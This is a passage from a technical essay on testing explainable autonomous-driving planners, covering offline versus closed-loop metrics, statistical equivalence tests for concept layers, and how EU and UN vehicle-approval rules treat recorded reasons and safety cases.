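In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) tested how well a network's prediction errors forecast how well it drives. They trained 45 networks to steer in CARLA, varying the training data, network size and training method. They evaluated each network at several stages of training, on recordings and in 25 driving trials. A rule-based expert controlled the speed.

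The table shows how strongly each error measure correlated with the share of trials completed in an unfamiliar town. A value of 1 would mean the measure predicted driving success perfectly.

| Error measure | Validation recordings | Strength of correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Squared steering error | Front camera | 0.39 |
| Squared steering error | Front camera, with disturbances to the steering | 0.54 |
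| Squared steering error | Front and side cameras | 0.77 |
| Absolute steering error | Front camera | 0.61 |
| Wrong choice of left, straight or right | Front camera | 0.65 |

A correlation of 0.39 means that the squared error accounts for about 15% of the variation in driving success. Codevilla and colleagues left out the half of the results with the largest errors, which probably lowers the correlation, but developers mostly use these scores to choose between decent models. Side cameras help because they show roughly what the car would see if it had turned off course, so the test includes situations the policy has to recover from.

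Two of the networks had similar prediction errors, but one crashed in every trial and the other completed most of them. The network that crashed made a few large steering errors in turns, which hardly affected its average error.

These networks are old and controlled only steering. But *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (2025) still calls it unclear whether offline scores reflect driving on the road, and proposes a new offline metric intended to reflect it more closely.

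Newer policies have an additional problem. *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2023) reports that, on nuScenes recordings, a policy using only ego status (measurements of the car's own motion, such as its speed) can match the best planning results. The paper names an imbalance in the dataset as one of the causes.

For example, suppose the driver carries on as before in 95 of 100 recorded moments and brakes for a hazard in the other five. A policy that assumes the car will always continue as before is off by 0.2 metres in the 95 moments and by 8 metres in the other five, so its average error is 0.95 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 8 = 0.59 metres. A policy that responds to every hazard but is always off by 0.7 metres gets a worse score.

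If a developer adds a concept layer to a policy that also receives the car's speed, and the open-loop error stays the same, both versions may be relying on the speed. The error would then be unchanged because the policy doesn't use the concepts, so the result wouldn't show that a policy can use concepts without driving worse.

On nuPlan, open-loop and closed-loop tests favour different planners. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (2023) reports that a rule-based planner more than twenty years old beat all the leading learned planners in closed loop. A hybrid of rules and learning won the 2023 nuPlan challenge against 24 other entries. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) finds the same split, with learned planners ahead in open loop and the rule-based Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) ahead in closed loop.

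IDM computes acceleration with a short formula from the car's speed and its distance from the vehicle ahead, so anyone can see why it brakes. Its success is imperfect evidence that a fully explainable planner can drive better than an opaque one, because a similar model drives the other cars in nuPlan's reactive simulation. *Towards learning-based planning* acknowledges that this may give IDM an advantage. We also can't infer much from the result about concept layers, which have to preserve the abilities of a learned planner.

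Recent work on explainable policies still uses both kinds of test. nuVLA reports open-loop scores, while PlanT 2.0 reports closed-loop scores. An open-loop result can show that an explanation layer changes the plans very little on recorded scenes, but it can't show what happens after a small difference takes the car away from the recorded path.

### Comparing a planner with itself

To measure how much an explanation layer worsens driving, a developer should compare the same planner with and without it. Both versions need the same training data and tuning effort. Otherwise the newer version may do better only because someone worked on it longer. A third version, with a layer of the same size but no concept labels, would show whether any loss in performance comes from the concepts or just from compressing the information into fewer numbers.

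The simulation should also include the time the explanation takes. Generating text delayed each of Huang and colleagues' plans by 1.5 seconds, during which a car at 30 km/h travels 12.5 metres. If the simulator pauses until the plan is ready, the score doesn't reflect this delay.

Results also vary from run to run. Two of Codevilla and colleagues' networks, with steering errors of 0.0065 and 0.0066, completed 9 and 14 of 25 trials (36% and 56%), but two equally good drivers could easily differ by that much. If driving scores vary between runs as much as PlanT's did, with a standard deviation of 6.5 points, a developer would need about 230 runs of each version to measure a difference to within one point. Running both versions on identical scenes with the same random events usually reduces this number considerably. A learned layer should also be trained several times, since one lucky training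 run can hide how much the layer usually worsens driving.

The lack of a statistically significant difference doesn't show that the two versions drive equally well, because a small test can miss even a large difference. An equivalence test requires evidence that any difference is small. Before seeing any results, the developer sets a margin, the largest acceptable loss in performance. The developer then calculates a confidence interval for the real loss, and the versions count as equivalent only if the whole interval is within the margin in both directions. If only worse driving matters, the developer can use a non-inferiority test, which requires only that the upper end of the interval be below the margin.

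The choice of scenes matters as much as the statistics. Suppose a developer runs a planner with and without a concept layer on the same 1,000 simulated scenes, and in 50 of them a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van.

| Version | Collisions in 950 ordinary scenes | Collisions in 50 van scenes | Scenes without a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without concepts | 19 | 10 | 97.1% |
| With concepts | 19 | 20 | 96.1% |

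The average falls by one percentage point, but collisions in the van scenes double. If the concept layer had also prevented ten of the collisions in ordinary scenes, both versions would average 97.1% despite the extra collisions in the van scenes.

An equivalence test on the average wouldn't detect this either. Suppose the developer set a margin of two points, and the version with concepts collided in all the scenes where the original did, plus ten more. The 90% confidence interval for the overall increase in collisions is roughly 0.5 to 1.5 points, so the version with concepts passes. In the van scenes, the increase is 20 points, with an interval of about 11 to 29. The dangerous scenes therefore need a separate margin and test.

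They also need enough examples. Suppose instead that the two versions gave different results in only four of the van scenes, with each version colliding in two where the other did not, so their collision totals were equal. The upper end of the interval would still be 6.6 points, above the five-point margin. With 200 such scenes and the same rate of disagreement, a concept layer that did no harm would pass about four times in five.

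Real data show the same effect. Codevilla and colleagues evaluated three existing networks on dashcam videos. The networks' accuracy was nearly identical when the human drove straight, between 90.0% and 90.4%, but ranged from 32.4% to 50.7% in turns. Overall accuracy, between 78.0% and 83.3%, gives little idea of that gap.

Even in closed-loop tests, a single score is not enough to judge a driving system. In the CARLA experiments, the distance driven between infractions had a correlation of only 0.44 with the share of the route completed. A developer should therefore report collisions, progress and broken rules as separate figures for each type of dangerous scene.

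### What EU law requires

Regulatory duties to record data, argue that a vehicle is safe and inform its occupants are different from a duty to explain a model's decision. The European Union's rules show these differences. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), in force with amendments from March 2026, governs the approval of fully automated vehicles. It covers vehicles that operate in a predefined area or on a predefined route, and automated valet parking.

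| Duty | Operative wording | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Record data | "Reason for the occurrence, as appropriate" | How anyone checks the reason |
| Argue safety | "free of unreasonable safety risks to vehicle occupants and other road users" | How the policy makes its decisions |
| Inform occupants | "wherever needed for safe operation and with regard to safety hazards" | Whether the information includes reasons for decisions |
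| Explain a model's decision | None in the performance requirements | – |

The recording duty comes closest to requiring an explanation. It applies to 17 kinds of occurrence, including collisions, system failures and the start of emergency operation. An ordinary stop for a pedestrian at a crossing isn't on the list. If the car brakes in an emergency, the system has to record a reason "as appropriate", but the regulation's 35 definitions don't include "reason".

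The duty also applies to the whole driving system, which matters in cases like the cyclist incident on CW-Net's test track. A record that gave "imminent collision with cyclist" as the reason for braking would have been correct, but it would not have shown that the planner had ignored the cyclist and that a backup system had stopped the car.

The manufacturer must show that the vehicle adds no risk compared with a manually driven one in similar service. It sets the acceptance criteria, considering accident data and, where available, data on how competent, careful drivers perform. A driving policy could meet this requirement by driving well enough, even if all the reasons it displayed were false.

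The regulation requires the system to warn occupants of major failures and the operating manual to describe what the system does. Manufacturers must also give the approval authority an outline of the software architecture. If it is detailed enough, this outline could show whether a displayed reason can affect the action, although that isn't why the regulation requires it. None of these requirements includes a test of faithfulness.

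The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) includes something close to an object removal test. It sets test scenarios for automated valet parking, in which cars may not exceed 30 km/h. In one scenario, a tester blocks the car's path with an object the size of the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect. The car must stop, then drive on after the tester removes the object.

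This is good evidence that the object kept the car waiting. It doesn't show which part of the system responded, and the regulation doesn't require the tester to compare the result with a displayed reason. A manufacturer whose car displays explanations could easily record the display during the same test and check whether the stated reason appears and disappears with the object.

The amendment also lifts a limit of 1,500 registrations per vehicle type per year, starting with valet parking. As more of these cars reach the road, faulty reasons for their decisions would affect more people, but the approval authority still sets the criteria for passing these tests.

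### Safety cases and voluntary standards

Several voluntary standards cover related subjects. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as a detector failing to recognise a pedestrian in unusual clothing. ISO/PAS 8800 covers the safety of AI in road vehicles, and UL 4600 covers the safety case for autonomous products. IEEE 7001, on the transparency of autonomous systems, is the closest to explanation. But a system can be transparent in the sense that it gives a reason whenever someone asks, even if the reason is false. A company that cites one of these standards to support its explanations should identify the relevant clause and the test it ran.

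A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a vehicle is safe enough to go on sale. Safety cases are central to the new United Nations rules on automated driving systems, as Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains. The UN's vehicle standards forum adopted the rules on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026).

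The new United Nations rules are not yet in force. Under the notice from the United Nations (2026), the regulation on vehicle approval counts as adopted unless more than one-fifth of the participating countries object within six months of 30 July 2026, so it can't take effect before the end of January 2027. A parallel Global Technical Regulation is meant for countries with other approval systems, including the United States. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each of those countries has to decide how much of it to adopt into national law.

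The session reports in UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describe rules that rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring after sale than on strict tests with pass marks. UNECE's draft *ADS guidance and interpretation document* uses "a competent and careful human driver" as the standard for how safely the car drives and has manufacturers explain how they apply it. NHTSA's summary of the draft global regulation has six headings, including driving, interaction with users, testing and the safety case, and none of them mentions explanations of individual decisions.

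A safety case could still include a claim that the explanations are faithful if the vehicle's safety depends on them. Suppose a manufacturer argues that safety drivers will notice when the planner has missed a cyclist, because the display won't show one. The manufacturer would need evidence that the display reflects what the planner responds to, which removal tests could supply, and evidence that drivers notice the omission in time, which could come from a trial with drivers. If the safety case doesn't rely on the display, approval of the vehicle isn't evidence that the displayed reasons are true.
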